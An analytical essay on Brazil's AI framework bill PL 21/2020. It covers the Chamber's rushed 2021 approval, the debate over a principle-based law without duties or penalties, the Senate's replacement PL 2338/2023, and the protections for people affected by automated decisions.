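# The debate over PL 21/2020, Eduardo Bismarck's light-touch AI bill in Brazil

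## What the Chamber approved in 2021, and the complaint that it was rushed

PL 21/2020 was a Brazilian bill (PL stands for *projeto de lei*) that set general principles for developing and using artificial intelligence. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed it on 29 September 2021, making it the first AI framework bill to pass either house of Brazil's Congress. It never became law. The Senate drafted its own longer, stricter bill and archived PL 21/2020 in December 2024. The debate has continued, partly because the Senate's bill then went to the Chamber, where some of the same people took it up.

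Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from the north-eastern state of Ceará, filed the bill in February 2020. Luísa Canziani, a deputy from Paraná in the south, was its rapporteur, the legislator who reports on a bill and may rewrite it. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Relatório de Atividades 2021* (2021) lists Bismarck as a reserve member of the Chamber's governing board and Canziani as an alternate on its science and technology committee. Canziani rewrote the bill heavily. The original bill had sixteen articles, and the approved text, PL 21-A/2020, has ten. Several of the best-known critiques address the original bill, so it matters which version a critic read.

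### The ten articles

The official text from the Câmara dos Deputados (2023) is dated 30 September 2021. Article 2 defines an AI system as one that works from goals set by humans and can learn, by processing data, to perceive and interpret its surroundings and interact with them, producing predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. It lists the techniques as machine learning, systems based on knowledge or logic, and statistical methods such as Bayesian inference. It excludes automation that only follows pre-programmed parameters and cannot learn. Hand-written expert systems therefore seem to be both on the list and excluded. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, 2022), a coalition of digital-rights and academic organisations, complained that the learning test was broad and not very objective.

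Article 3 lists aims, including competitiveness, a place for Brazil in global value chains, better public services and environmental protection. Article 4 adds fifteen "foundations". These include free enterprise and the freedom of business models, as well as human rights, non-discrimination and privacy. Another foundation encourages self-regulation and provides that codes of conduct may count as a sign of compliance. The last is harmony with existing statutes, including the LGPD (the general data protection law of 2018) and the Consumer Code of 1990.

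Article 5 lists eight principles: beneficial purpose, human-centredness, non-discrimination, the pursuit of neutrality, transparency, security and prevention, responsible innovation, and availability of data. Most are general, but the last sets a specific rule that using protected texts and databases to train an AI system does not infringe copyright, so long as the owner can still exploit the work normally. CDR, otherwise a critic of the bill, wanted the Senate to keep that clause and extend it to images and other works.

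Article 6 lets public authorities write specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law, and the competent body in each sector must write them. The rules must be proportionate to concrete risks, which the authority weighs against the system's benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI. Before adopting any new rule, the authority must hold a public consultation and carry out a regulatory impact analysis. The article also favours basing future liability rules on fault, so an injured person would generally have to show that the defendant acted negligently or wrongly.

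Article 7 sets out nine guidelines for federal, state and municipal governments on promoting AI, covering matters such as research investment, workforce training and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules). Under article 8, the federal executive issues regulations and sector bodies apply them. Those bodies also monitor how operators manage risk, recognise self-regulatory institutions and "establish rights, duties and responsibilities", so much of the substance would have been decided later, outside Congress. Article 9 reserves legislation on AI to the federal level because some state assemblies had already begun to legislate. Article 10 brings the law into force ninety days after publication.

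Brazilian lawyers call a statute like this *principiológica*, or principle-based: it states aims and leaves detailed duties to later rules.

### Who was for it and who was against

The critics came mostly from digital-rights groups and universities. CDR had 51 member organisations in 2022. Two of them also argued against the bill under their own names, so their complaints and CDR's are not fully independent evidence. These were the Instituto de Referência em Internet e Sociedade (IRIS), a research institute, and Data Privacy Brasil, which combines a training school with a non-profit research association. A separate group of judges, lawyers and computer scientists worked through the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private university and research foundation.

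The trade associations took the other side. Brasscom represents information technology and digital companies. Its president, Gallindo (2022), said in *Audiência Pública* that it had 87 business groups as members, including Apple. ABES represents software companies. Both signed ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021), which urged the Chamber to pass Canziani's text. The fifteen signatories also included groups representing credit bureaus and shopkeepers, as well as the São Paulo commerce federation.

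Businesses were also divided, and a short federal law was a compromise even among them. At a Chamber hearing in July 2021, reported by ABES, Rafael Sebben of the IT federation Fenainfo said his organisation was "very opposed to any type of regulation" because the LGPD and the Consumer Code already covered much of the field. ABES's representative, Loren Spíndola, wanted changes to the text but thought a legal framework would give companies more certainty, especially as the states were starting to act.

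### From urgency to the vote

The Chamber approved the bill almost twenty months after Bismarck filed it on 4 February 2020, but spent little of that time examining it. In a debate on 16 July 2021, which the Senado Federal recorded, a speaker remarked that the bill had only recently begun to move through the Chamber, and under urgency.

The urgency procedure lets a bill go to the floor without the usual committee stages. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert lists an approval by the Chamber on 6 July 2021, which was probably the urgency vote, since the Chamber did not pass the bill itself until September. Urgency was certainly in force two days later, when Canziani had to defend it at the science and technology committee's hearing. She said it would take the discussion to the floor and give it prominence, and she promised to widen the debate so that the text would be "ripe for voting".

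The final vote came 83 days after that hearing. According to the industry manifesto, Canziani presented the new version on 28 September, and the deputies voted on the 29th. People outside the Chamber had about a day to compare the new wording with the old and write to a deputy about it, unless someone had shown them a draft.

The Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021) lists the speakers on the 29th in order. Party representatives first argued over a motion to take the bill off the agenda. Canziani then delivered her report from the floor. The Workers' Party (PT) moved to postpone the discussion by one session, and its deputy Leo de Brito said that the text needed adjustments. The discussion went ahead, and five deputies spoke besides the rapporteur. Brito then withdrew his party's obstruction motions, and Bismarck thanked him before the vote.

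The Chamber passed the AI bill by 413 votes to 15, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021). The PT ended up voting in favour. The news site Congresso em Foco reported that the left-wing PSOL was the only party to vote against, and that the Chamber then rejected two PT amendments, one on impact studies and one on user participation. That day the deputies also passed a cooking-gas subsidy for poor families, a ban on putting down dogs and cats at zoonosis centres and a measure on jobs for victims of domestic violence.

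With a margin that wide, a slower process probably would not have changed the result, though it might have produced a better text.

### The complaint and the reply

PSOL's leader, Talíria Petrone, made a fairly mild version of the complaint. According to The Rio Times, she conceded that the text had improved and called the topic worthy, but said it deserved "a broader and longer debate", like the one over the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on the rights of internet users. She wanted gaps to be found before anyone tried to enforce the AI law. Gustavo Rodrigues of IRIS had made the same comparison at the July hearing, where he also cited the LGPD as a law made with broad participation.

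Salomão, Leme and colleagues in the FGV group argued in *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020* that putting the original bill on the floor agenda under urgency was incompatible with the public debate the subject needed, because experts had not reached even a minimal consensus. They asked for more hearings, new public consultations and a dedicated working group. They noted that, by comparison, the European Commission had collected 1,215 contributions before publishing its AI proposal in April 2021.

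After the vote, IRIS and CDR both criticized the process behind the approved text. In *Inteligência artificial e regulação*, a set of slides for IRIS, Rená listed low openness to participation first among the bill's faults and recommended a transparent, collaborative redraft before any further vote. In 2022, CDR described the bill's path through the Chamber as "hurried" and said that basic uncertainties had persisted throughout.

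Canziani answered on the floor that the text already drew on the best foreign work, taking risk-based management from the European Union and AI concepts from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. She said that "if we do not approve this today", Brazil would be holding back investment in technology. The manifesto answered that the debate had been maturing. It said that some of the signatories had followed the debate for years, that the first half of 2021 had brought notable progress, and that the government had adopted a national AI strategy that April.

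The investment argument is weak. In the remarks that Congresso em Foco quoted, Canziani named no investment that depended on the date, and the Chamber's vote could not create legal certainty by itself because the Senate still had to act. The Senate did not formally read the bill until 3 February 2022, more than four months later, so the one-session delay that the PT asked for would have done no harm.

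The claim of maturity deserves more consideration because it is narrow. The signatories thought Brazil was ready for a law of principles. They granted that a "fine and in-depth" debate was still to come, and wanted it to happen sector by sector, once people could observe concrete uses. If the bill really decided very little, a short debate was enough.

The approved text did settle some questions, however. It would have created a copyright exception for AI training, taken the subject away from the states, set a high bar for any new AI rule and made future liability rules favour defendants by default. Some people stood to lose from each of these provisions. The national strategy doesn't much support the industry side either. A passage Rená quoted from it calls for enough time for the various interested parties to identify and work out the main principles. The way the bill was passed also fits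 awkwardly with its article 6, which would have required a regulator to hold a widely advertised public consultation, open to everyone interested, before issuing a rule affecting AI. The Chamber passed the framework for all such rules one day after the final version appeared.

### Counting the hearings

The Chamber held at least one hearing on the bill in 2021, and probably more. ABES's account of the session on 8 July names five outside speakers. Three came from business federations (Spíndola, Sebben and Ítalo Nogueira of the IT federation Assespro), one from the University of São Paulo (Fábio Cozman, who directs its AI centre) and one from a digital-rights organisation (Rodrigues). *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 021/2020* adds a sixth speaker, its author Curado, from the private innovation centre CPQD.

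Other sessions appear to have taken place. Data Privacy Brasil (2021) mentions that its founder, Bruno Bioni, spoke at a hearing of the same committee, but doesn't give the date. The manifesto refers to "public hearings" in the plural, but doesn't separate the Chamber's from the Senate's. None of these accounts gives the total number of hearings.

None of the five speakers in ABES's report on the 8 July session pressed for a quick vote. Nogueira wanted the law to cover only the use of AI, not research and development. Cozman warned against restricting researchers and noted that the European Union expected to spend another two or three years on its proposal. ABES summed up the session as a call for caution. The industry enthusiasm of late September came after Canziani had changed the text.

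Critics did have some influence in those weeks. Petrone said the text had improved, and Bismarck, in his thanks after the vote, singled out the federal judge Caroline Tauk. She was one of the researchers behind the FGV note, which had called the urgency procedure incompatible with proper debate, so at least one of those researchers had apparently worked with him. This was a form of consultation, but it depended on whom Bismarck happened to know.

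The Senate later heard from far more people than the Chamber did. Gomes (2024), in *Parecer*, his report as the Senate's rapporteur, counts twelve hearings by the expert commission that took over the subject in 2022, with 54 speakers and more than thirty hours of presentations. The count of hearings is slightly generous, since all twelve took place on only four days and could be counted as four. The commission also received 103 written submissions and ran a two-day international seminar with another 24 speakers. A Senate committee then heard 83 people in fourteen sessions in late 2023. If the Chamber had held three or four hearings the size of the July one, it would have heard perhaps two dozen people.

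The Senate also heard from a wider range of people. Speakers at a July 2024 hearing included the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat, the president of a children's writers' association and the head of a voice-dubbing group. They had an obvious stake in a copyright exception for AI training, and nobody like them appears among the known speakers of July 2021. Image and text generators had not yet reached the general public in 2021, and few artists were paying attention, which helps explain their absence but is also an argument for waiting.

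On this evidence, the complaint about speed is mostly justified. The Chamber heard some outside views and changed the text in response. But the deputies had the final version for only a day, and the stated reason for hurrying is inconsistent with the Senate's calendar.

### What became of the bill

The Senate started again instead of amending the approved text. In early 2022 its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a Commission of Jurists to draft a replacement for PL 21/2020 and two related Senate bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* lists Bioni, a critic of the original bill, among the members.

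Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) welcomed the commission but objected to its membership. In its open letter of 23 February 2022, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the coalition pointed out that the commission had no black or indigenous jurists and took no account of regional balance or of the people whom AI systems affect. It also objected to leaving the subject to lawyers alone, since judging opacity, discrimination or levels of risk also takes computer scientists and social scientists. CDR asked Pacheco to appoint more members, and asked the commission for thematic groups and for public hearings with gender and racial parity. The hearings took place in April and May, and Gomes reports that the organisers arranged the panels to represent several sectors as well as different racial and gender identities. Speaking on a panel did not give participants a vote on the draft, which CDR had also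 sought by asking for more commission members.

The commission worked from 30 March to 7 December 2022 and produced a report of more than nine hundred pages with a draft bill. Pacheco filed the bill as PL 2338/2023. The original version had 45 articles, with chapters on the rights of affected people, risk categories, civil liability and supervision.

The Senate also made late revisions and used urgency, as Canziani and the Chamber had, but it had done much more work before that stage. According to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*, the Senate's log of the bill's progress, Gomes submitted revised versions of his report on 28 November, 3 December and 5 December 2024. The committee approved the last version the day he submitted it and requested urgency for the floor. Senators kept proposing amendments until the day of the final vote. On 10 December the full Senate passed the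 bill, which sorts AI systems by level of risk and had attracted almost two hundred amendments in committee, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported.

The passage of PL 2338/2023 made PL 21/2020 moot, and the Senate archived PL 21/2020 and six other AI bills the same night.

Because PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, it then needed the Chamber's approval, and Canziani returned as chair of the Chamber's special committee on the bill. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), which named Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, set aside June to September 2025 for public hearings, before any drafting, and promised panels with "multiple views". The critics had asked for roughly this order of work in 2021. The Chamber's legislative consultants Carneiro and Fernandes (2025) recorded in *Informação Técnica* that Canziani was still opening sessions in mid-September. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) observed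 the hearings and sorted the speakers by sector to see how evenly the committee had spread its invitations. In June 2026 the Chamber postponed its vote on the bill.

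## Whether a law of general principles would bind anyone

Supporters and critics agreed that the approved text created no regulator and set no penalties. Industry groups thought this was the right way to start, because existing law and later rules would cover what the text left out. Critics thought it would have very little effect.

### The case for principles

Bismarck argued briefly for the original bill in its written justification, which Krost summarises in *Projeto de Lei No 21/2020 e a Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*. He wrote that AI "is transforming societies, economic sectors and the world of work". He cited the OECD's 2019 principles for responsible AI, which 42 countries including Brazil had signed, and promised a people-centred approach that would also serve innovation and productivity. According to CDR, he also thought the spread of AI made it imperative to legislate on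 rights and duties.

The original bill had one article of rights and another of duties for "AI agents", meaning whoever develops or operates a system, so Bismarck was defending a law with duties from the start. Beyond the bill's justification, he seems to have argued little in public for this kind of law. When a Senate committee discussed the replacement bill in April 2024, he said he was glad to see Congress debating the subject (Senado Federal, *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial*, 2024).

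The defence of a principle-based law comes mostly from Canziani. On the day of the vote she called the technology dynamic and constantly evolving, The Rio Times reported. The argument is roughly that detailed duties written for today's systems go out of date or block uses nobody foresaw, while aims such as transparency or safety last longer. On this view, Congress should put the aims in a statute and leave the details to rules that are easier to revise.

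ABES's manifesto, which had fifteen signatories, argued that the real risks of AI were still poorly understood, and that the United States and Europe agreed only that its regulation should be based on risk. It also argued that AI reaches well beyond data protection, since systems that help to find oil or grow crops may process no personal data at all. It therefore called for regulators who know each sector to judge problems in context, "without prior prohibitions". Finally, it argued that Brazil needed neither a new authority nor penalties specific to AI, because the country was short of public money and already had robust institutions for protecting individual rights.

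The point about sectors is a good one, since a health regulator knows more about diagnostic software than a general AI office would. But a statute that holds only principles leaves the duties to later rules, and the conditions in article 6 of the approved text made those rules hard to write. The signatories supported the text even though they were relying on those rules.

Some supporters wanted even less detail. TozziniFreire Advogados (2022) told the Commission of Jurists that principles without specific duties were the best approach, and asked it to delete two of the three disclosure requirements in the transparency clause. But the firm also wanted regulation to sort activities by risk rather than by sector, which was nearly the opposite of the manifesto's plan.

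### What industry wanted changed

Sergio Paulo Gallindo, the president of Brasscom, told the commission on 29 April 2022 that Brasscom considered PL 21/2020 "a good bill" with room for improvement (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). In his slides, he credited the bill with principles, definitions, rights and some duties.

He proposed fairly substantial improvements. He wanted the law to classify AI as software, because that would settle questions of tax and copyright. He also wanted a more precise, technical definition. He normally thought statutes should not cover technical matters, but made an exception for the definition to provide legal certainty. His model was the European Commission's proposal, which listed AI techniques in an annex. Article 2 of the approved text already names almost the same three families of techniques, so the main difference is that its list is open,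 whereas the European one was closed.

Gallindo also said that the European proposal limited the state's own use of AI, but the Brazilian bill did not deal with this. His outline for a better law included precautions and limits for public bodies.

For supervision, he proposed using existing agencies and creating an advisory AI council with members from several sectors, modeled on Brazil's Internet Steering Committee. The council would monitor and promote AI, issue opinions and coordinate strategy, but it could not punish anyone. Gallindo cited Anvisa, the health regulator, as a capable agency and thought it better placed than any other public body to assess medical AI.

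He added that advanced countries regulate late to encourage innovation, and that regulation should be "surgical". This is hard to reconcile with the European proposal he had just described, which named high-risk activities in advance.

Another industry association, P&D Brasil, which represents Brazilian technology manufacturers, asked for a much more detailed law at the same hearing. Its legal adviser, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, said that the statute itself had to settle who would supervise AI. Any central body, he said, should set the basic rules and coordinate the sector regulators. He also wanted penalties defined in advance, as in the LGPD, because knowing the range of sanctions gives companies stability.

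Fabricio da Mota Alves, a member of the commission, passed on a warning from the Lisbon law professor Domingos Farinho that if legislators left supervision open, the courts would take it over and do it badly. Camargo agreed, saying that case law takes a long time to settle and that uncertainty makes investment more expensive. This is a strong reply to the manifesto because it is based on the same concern for predictability.

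P&D Brasil was probably in a minority, though. The Consultoria Legislativa do Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022) sorted 102 written submissions to the commission by type of author. Most private-sector contributors praised the principle-based approach. Several civil-society and academic groups criticised it, and individual contributors were divided.

### Nothing to enforce

Data Privacy Brasil made the most careful objection, in a technical note on the original bill. The group accepted that strict lists of permitted and forbidden conduct had often failed, and that principles can guide developers and give citizens something to invoke until institutions are ready for more specific duties. But it argued that the bill contained little besides principles, so it missed the chance to regulate AI even minimally and, like existing voluntary ethics codes, could not be enforced. The group wanted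 a mixture of principles and firmer rules.

That verdict was harsh, since the original bill had an article setting out duties. Canziani's rewrite dropped that article, so the objection applies more strongly to the approved text.

Krost, a labour judge, had a related worry about the original bill. Under Brazil's constitution, only a law can require a person to do something or refrain from it. Krost wrote that a text this abstract might end up as a "programmatic" norm, a recommendation instead of a binding rule, and he thought it prudent to follow the law with detailed regulation.

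Writing about the approved text in June 2022, CDR argued that oversight presupposes obligations and penalties for breaking them, so a regulator created under a law without either would have nothing to supervise. It questioned whether Brazil should keep setting up an authority for each new technology, but warned that without an independent body the law might exist only on paper. Its position on a regulator was closer to the manifesto's than one might expect, and their main disagreement was over duties.

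Academic groups made similar complaints. The consultants quote the Fundação Getulio Vargas's centre for research on the judiciary as objecting that the text didn't set out responsibilities clearly or fix penalties. They don't record which version the centre meant, but neither had penalties. A research group at Mackenzie, a university in São Paulo, said the bill didn't define which bodies could enforce it.

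The Mackenzie criticism is only partly fair, because Article 8 of the approved text did leave supervision to the sector bodies. The responsible regulator is obvious for a bank or a drug company, but much less so for recruitment software or a face-recognition camera in a shop.

The approved text also had some binding language, most of it aimed at the state. Article 6 listed guidelines that public authorities "must" observe when they regulate AI. A company could have challenged a regulator for skipping the impact analysis much more easily than anyone could have challenged a company for ignoring the principles.

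### The non-discrimination clause in practice

Suppose a firm uses AI to screen job applicants, and the system rejects black candidates more often than equally qualified white ones, though nobody intended this. Two of the principles in article 5 are relevant to this case.

Item III defines non-discrimination as "mitigation of the possibility" of using systems for discriminatory, unlawful or abusive purposes. Item IV, on the pursuit of neutrality, is a "recommendation" that AI developers and operators try to identify and mitigate biases contrary to existing law. IRIS's 2022 submission, *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues), objected that these clauses had little legal force and set no consequence for a breach.

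A judge would struggle to apply article 5 on its own. The word "purposes" in item III suggests intent, so the item may not cover accidental bias. Item IV covers it but only recommends action. Item III also doesn't say who must carry out the mitigation or how much would be enough.

Principles can have legal effect in Brazilian legal thought. Data Privacy Brasil cites the German legal theorist Robert Alexy, who describes them as norms that require something to be realised as far as law and circumstances allow. On that view, a judge could use article 5 to interpret other statutes, or to help decide whether the firm had taken reasonable care. But the principle here requires only mitigating the possibility of discriminatory use. According to Krost's account, article 6 of the original bill prohibited such use outright. The wording therefore got weaker during the rewrite, and brevity doesn't explain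 why, since a ban would have been just as short.

Existing law gives the judge more to rely on. CDR lists the constitution's provisions against racism, a 1989 statute on crimes of racial prejudice, and the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil promulgated in January 2022. The LGPD also has a non-discrimination principle, with an authority and sanctions to enforce it. That authority could intervene because the screening system processes applicants' personal data.

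The manifesto's signatories were therefore right that a rejected applicant would have some law to rely on. But that law would apply without PL 21/2020, and article 5 would add very little to it. Article 5 might even do some harm, because the firm's lawyers could argue that Congress, when it legislated on AI specifically, had asked only for mitigation. The clause requiring harmony with the LGPD and other statutes would count against that argument, but Silva and colleagues feared that the wording left room, at least implicitly, for systems with no duty to avoid discriminatory use.

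A regulator could not realistically fine the firm under article 5, which has no penalty. But it could write a rule requiring tests for bias and cite article 5 as the aim, if it first met the conditions in article 6.

The appeal to existing law is weakest where AI handles no personal data, because the LGPD does not apply there. A system that ranks neighbourhoods for investment, for example, could disadvantage black residents without processing data about any of them. The signatories themselves had stressed that much of AI falls outside data protection law.

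CDR and IRIS both wanted the law to include an explicit commitment to anti-racism. CDR wanted to make that commitment a condition for the legal validity of developing or using AI. It conceded that an abstract legal norm is of little immediate use to a programmer, so it also asked for impact reports.

### The quarrel over the definition

In submissions collected by the Consultoria Legislativa do Senado Federal, the banking federation Febraban called the bill's definition of AI too broad, while a society for AI ethics, AIRES, and the Catholic university PUCRS jointly called it too restrictive. AIRES and PUCRS proposed deleting the sentence excluding automation that cannot learn, because it would leave out industrial robots that follow fixed rules and Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which worked by logic and search.

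ABES defended the exclusion, arguing that without it the law might regulate spreadsheet formulas. Business groups also disagreed among themselves about the definition. Brasscom wanted a narrower one to avoid excessive regulation, while the industrial and commercial federations of São Paulo preferred a generic one.

The approved text imposed hardly any obligations, although much of this argument assumed that the definition would decide who bore them. Even a broad definition would therefore have had little effect on ABES's spreadsheet. The main practical effect would have been on regulators, because article 6 protected only systems that met the definition. Oddly for a law about AI, an agency could have regulated a fixed scoring formula more easily than a learning system that did the same job.

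Silva and colleagues thought that excluding simple automation was correct, but saw a bigger fault in Article 2 of the approved text, which defined only one term. The European proposal defined 44, including the supplier, importer and user of a system and the data for training and testing it. A law needs to define such roles when it assigns them duties. The original bill had defined AI agents, the life cycle of a system and the impact report, but the approved text dropped those definitions along with the duties.

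### What CDR wanted to keep

CDR wanted the Senate to keep some of the text. It called two items that Canziani had added to article 4 "extremely salutary". One protects free competition under Brazil's 2011 competition law, and the other is the clause on harmony with existing statutes.

CDR argued that AI can strengthen companies that already dominate a market. Firms can use it to adjust prices so quickly that they end up coordinating them, and executives can then blame the algorithm and deny knowing anything. But by CDR's own argument about enforcement, a general clause on competition would achieve little. CDR seems to have recognized this, since it also asked for objective criteria for competition offences involving AI and for investigators who understand how algorithms behave.

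The copyright exception for training data is a better example of a provision that would have had a practical effect. CDR wanted to keep it at least for research, development and innovation. It cited the immunologist Helder Nakaya, who used a collection of photographs of a parasite to build an algorithm that can spot it with an ordinary microscope. Having to find and pay every rights holder might have made such a project impossible. CDR argued in June 2022 that mining extracts information from a work and does not compete with it. That argument was easier to make before image and text generators reached the general public.

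The law professor Allan Rocha de Souza also welcomed the clause at the April 2022 hearing, though he thought its wording needed work. He said Brazilian researchers are at a disadvantage in international projects because their partners in countries such as Singapore or Japan have to do the data mining. Estela Aranha, a member of the commission, worried that the companies with the most computing power would gain most from free access.

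The exception is listed among the principles in article 5 but works as an ordinary rule, because it makes a specific act lawful if a condition is met. The Chamber was able to write a precise provision when it wanted one, even in a ten-article law about a changing technology.

### Duties and fines in the Senate's bill

PL 2338/2023 follows the other model CDR described, with specific obligations for each level of risk and penalties for breaking them. Brasil de Fato reported that a late draft listed systems of excessive and high risk, and that its requirements included impact assessments and measures to prevent discriminatory bias. An earlier attempt to vote on the Senate committee's report failed, which the outlet attributed to lobbying by technology companies and the national industry confederation and to resistance from the right.

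The text the Senate passed allows fines of up to 50 million reais per infraction, or up to 2 per cent of turnover for a company. It also sets up a national supervision system, the SIA, in which the data protection authority coordinates the sector regulators. This is close to what Camargo had asked for, and it keeps the sector regulators that the manifesto's signatories and Gallindo valued. The government later sent Congress a companion bill to create the SIA, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026). In a May 2026 opinion piece in that newspaper, the writer warned that a framework meant to provide predictability could make the rules less predictable if the Chamber left it unchanged.

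Canziani had similar doubts about the Senate's bill. She told Congresso em Foco (2025) that it had made many advances, but that small and medium-sized developers might not be able to afford to comply with such complex legislation. She described her own 2021 text as the product of "a moment of transition", before ChatGPT, when people were not yet talking about generative AI. She said it was meant to be a much more principle-based law that would give a direction, and she thought Congress could still reuse some of its ideas.

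Her account is plausible as history, but it weakens the original argument for principles, which was mainly that they would outlast changes in technology. ChatGPT appeared fourteen months after the vote, and by 2025 the rapporteur herself was explaining her text by when it was written. A detailed law from 2021 would also have needed revision, so this doesn't prove that the Chamber should have written one. Still, parts of the short text had become dated. Its definition omits content from the list of outputs, although the European proposal of April 2021 had included it. The approved text mentions chatbots elsewhere, so a court would probably have applied it to ChatGPT, but the definition fits awkwardly.

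Canziani told Congresso em Foco that the LGPD, the Civil Code and the Consumer Code already deal with many of the questions AI raises, and that Congress did not necessarily need to pass new legislation on liability.

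## Rights for people affected by AI decisions

Canziani's appeal to existing law matters most for people denied a loan, a job or a state benefit by an AI system. Critics said the approved text gave these people no enforceable rights. Silva and colleagues at IRIS considered the lack of a right to have automated decisions reviewed a notable gap. CDR thought every citizen would inevitably be subject to such a decision at some point.

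Public bodies were already using AI. Coding Rights (2022), a research organisation that belongs to CDR, sent freedom-of-information requests to 45 federal bodies, and 23 replied that they used AI in some form, some perhaps only in pilots. The results date from October 2021, a month after the Chamber's vote. Coding Rights also reported that outsiders knew little or nothing about whether anyone had assessed the risks beforehand.

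### What the rewrite took out

Most of the rights and duties in Bismarck's original bill, which fell on AI agents (developers and operators), disappeared in Canziani's version.

| | Original bill (February 2020) | Approved text (September 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Right to information | Article 7: who is responsible for the system, the criteria and procedures behind results that harm the person, and how the system uses their sensitive data | Article 5: whether the person is communicating directly with an AI system, who operates it, and its general criteria if it poses a relevant risk to fundamental rights |
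| Going to court | Article 8: individual or collective claims | No equivalent |
| Duties | Article 9: a list for AI agents, including a risk assessment before deployment | No list; under article 8, sector bodies would set duties later |
| Impact reports | Article 2 defines them; article 13 lets public bodies ask for their publication | No reports; under article 6, authorities may ask about safety measures in high-risk cases |
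| Review of a decision | None | None |

The clause on going to court was the smallest loss, because Brazilian law already allows individual and collective claims. The list of duties mattered more. Salomão and colleagues argued that the duties made the original bill binding law, even without penalties. They distinguished coercion, the state's power to make someone comply, from punishment for a breach. On that reading, a rejected borrower could have asked a court to order the bank to disclose its criteria.

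The approved text kept a right to information but moved it into the list of principles and narrowed it. A person could learn only the "general criteria" of a system, and only if the system posed a relevant risk to fundamental rights. Both versions protected trade secrets.

The original bill included an impact report in which AI agents would describe a system's life cycle and the safeguards at each phase. Data Privacy Brasil welcomed the report but found it underdeveloped, because article 13 set no deadlines, method or minimum content. The group also wanted it to cover more than privacy, since AI can affect freedoms such as religion and association. It cited Canada, where government departments assess an algorithmic system at the design stage and again before use, then publish the result. The approved text kept only a principle that agents should document their internal management and a power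 for authorities to ask questions in high-risk cases, and an affected person could demand neither the documentation nor the answers.

The complaint that the bill gave people no rights mostly applies to Canziani's version, but not to Bismarck's. Neither version gave people a way to have an AI decision reviewed.

The PT tried to restore some protection on the floor with two amendments, but both were rejected. According to Congresso em Foco, one would have required an impact study, with a public report, before anyone developed a high-risk AI system. That went further than the original bill, which left it to public bodies to request publication. The other called for ways for users to participate effectively in preventing social discrimination by AI programs. By then the PT had promised its votes for the main text, so it had little bargaining power left.

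The amendment on impact studies would have required someone to decide which systems needed a study, because the approved text mentioned high risk without defining it. In *Contribuições escritas*, their submission for the AI ethics society AIRES and two graduate programmes at PUCRS, Sarlet, Corrêa and Oliveira (2022) warned that this omission would leave judges to decide levels of risk. They too wanted compulsory impact assessments, and they proposed that outside auditors examine the criteria of risky systems under a confidentiality agreement, which would partly address concerns about trade secrets.

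### What CDR asked for

In its June 2022 submission on the approved text, CDR asked for much more than the original bill had offered. It said people should know that an algorithmic system exists, how it uses their data and how it may affect them. They should also be able to object to the processing, get an explanation, contest the decision and have a human review it. CDR argued that citizens should not have to trace data through several companies and products to find out what had happened to them.

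CDR also wanted impact assessments to cover human rights in general and to consider harm to groups as well as individuals. It recommended assessing systems at least five times: at the start of design, after development, after any substantial change, before purchase or use, and periodically afterwards. Civil society, academics and users, especially those from marginalised groups, would take part from the time risks were first identified, and the public could read the results, subject to trade secrets. This would be a lot of work for a small company, though CDR's concluding recommendation was about high-risk systems.

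The proposed anti-racism duty would require AI technologies to work actively against racial inequality that comes from treating physical or genetic traits as a cause of someone's intellect, culture, behaviour or personality. This wording might miss a common form of discrimination. For example, a recruitment tool that marks down certain postcodes could reject mostly black applicants without relying on any causal claim about race. CDR separately asked for a duty to identify and eliminate racist bias, which would cover the postcode case.

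Finally, CDR listed five uses that the law should ban:

- facial recognition in public spaces
- predictive policing
- autonomous weapons
- emotion recognition
- social scoring, which rates people's trustworthiness from their conduct or personality and can restrict their rights as a result

A regulator could add others. CDR argued that policing tools learn from data already distorted by structural racism and so direct more surveillance at the same groups. It objected to emotion recognition partly because there is no scientific basis for reading emotions from facial expressions alone.

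### How far existing law protects a rejected applicant

The manifesto's signatories and Canziani replied that Brazil already had laws for these problems. An example from recruitment shows how far that is true.

Suppose a retailer's CV-scoring tool automatically rejects an applicant who falls below the cut-off. Article 20 of the LGPD covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and affect the person's interests, so it applies to her. She can ask for a review and for clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision. If the retailer withholds this information on grounds of trade secrecy, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

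But the article doesn't require a person to do the review, so the retailer could run her CV through software again. Congress voted in 2019 to require human reviewers, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause. The article also doesn't clearly entitle her to the reasons for her own rejection, as opposed to an account of how the scoring works. It doesn't oblige the retailer to change the result either. Silva and colleagues compared this area of law with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which calls for people to have access to the reasons for a decision and a way to seek its correction.

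Suppose a recruiter looks at an AI tool's ranking and phones the top ten candidates, but not the applicant ranked fortieth. A person technically made the decision, so on a literal reading of "solely automated" the applicant has no right to a review, even though the ranking almost entirely determined the outcome. The same problem arises in government. Silva and colleagues cite a policy paper by Transparência Brasil, with contributions from IRIS, which found that public bodies often use automated tools to support decisions, but that these decisions generally can't be called solely automated. The paper warned that a literal reading would create a right that people could almost never claim.

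In this second case, the approved text would have helped her a little, though she still would have had no way to challenge the result. It gave her a right to know the system's general criteria even if the decision was not fully automated. Silva and colleagues called the transparency clause a step backwards from the LGPD, but the approved text also required harmony with the LGPD, so she could probably have relied on both.

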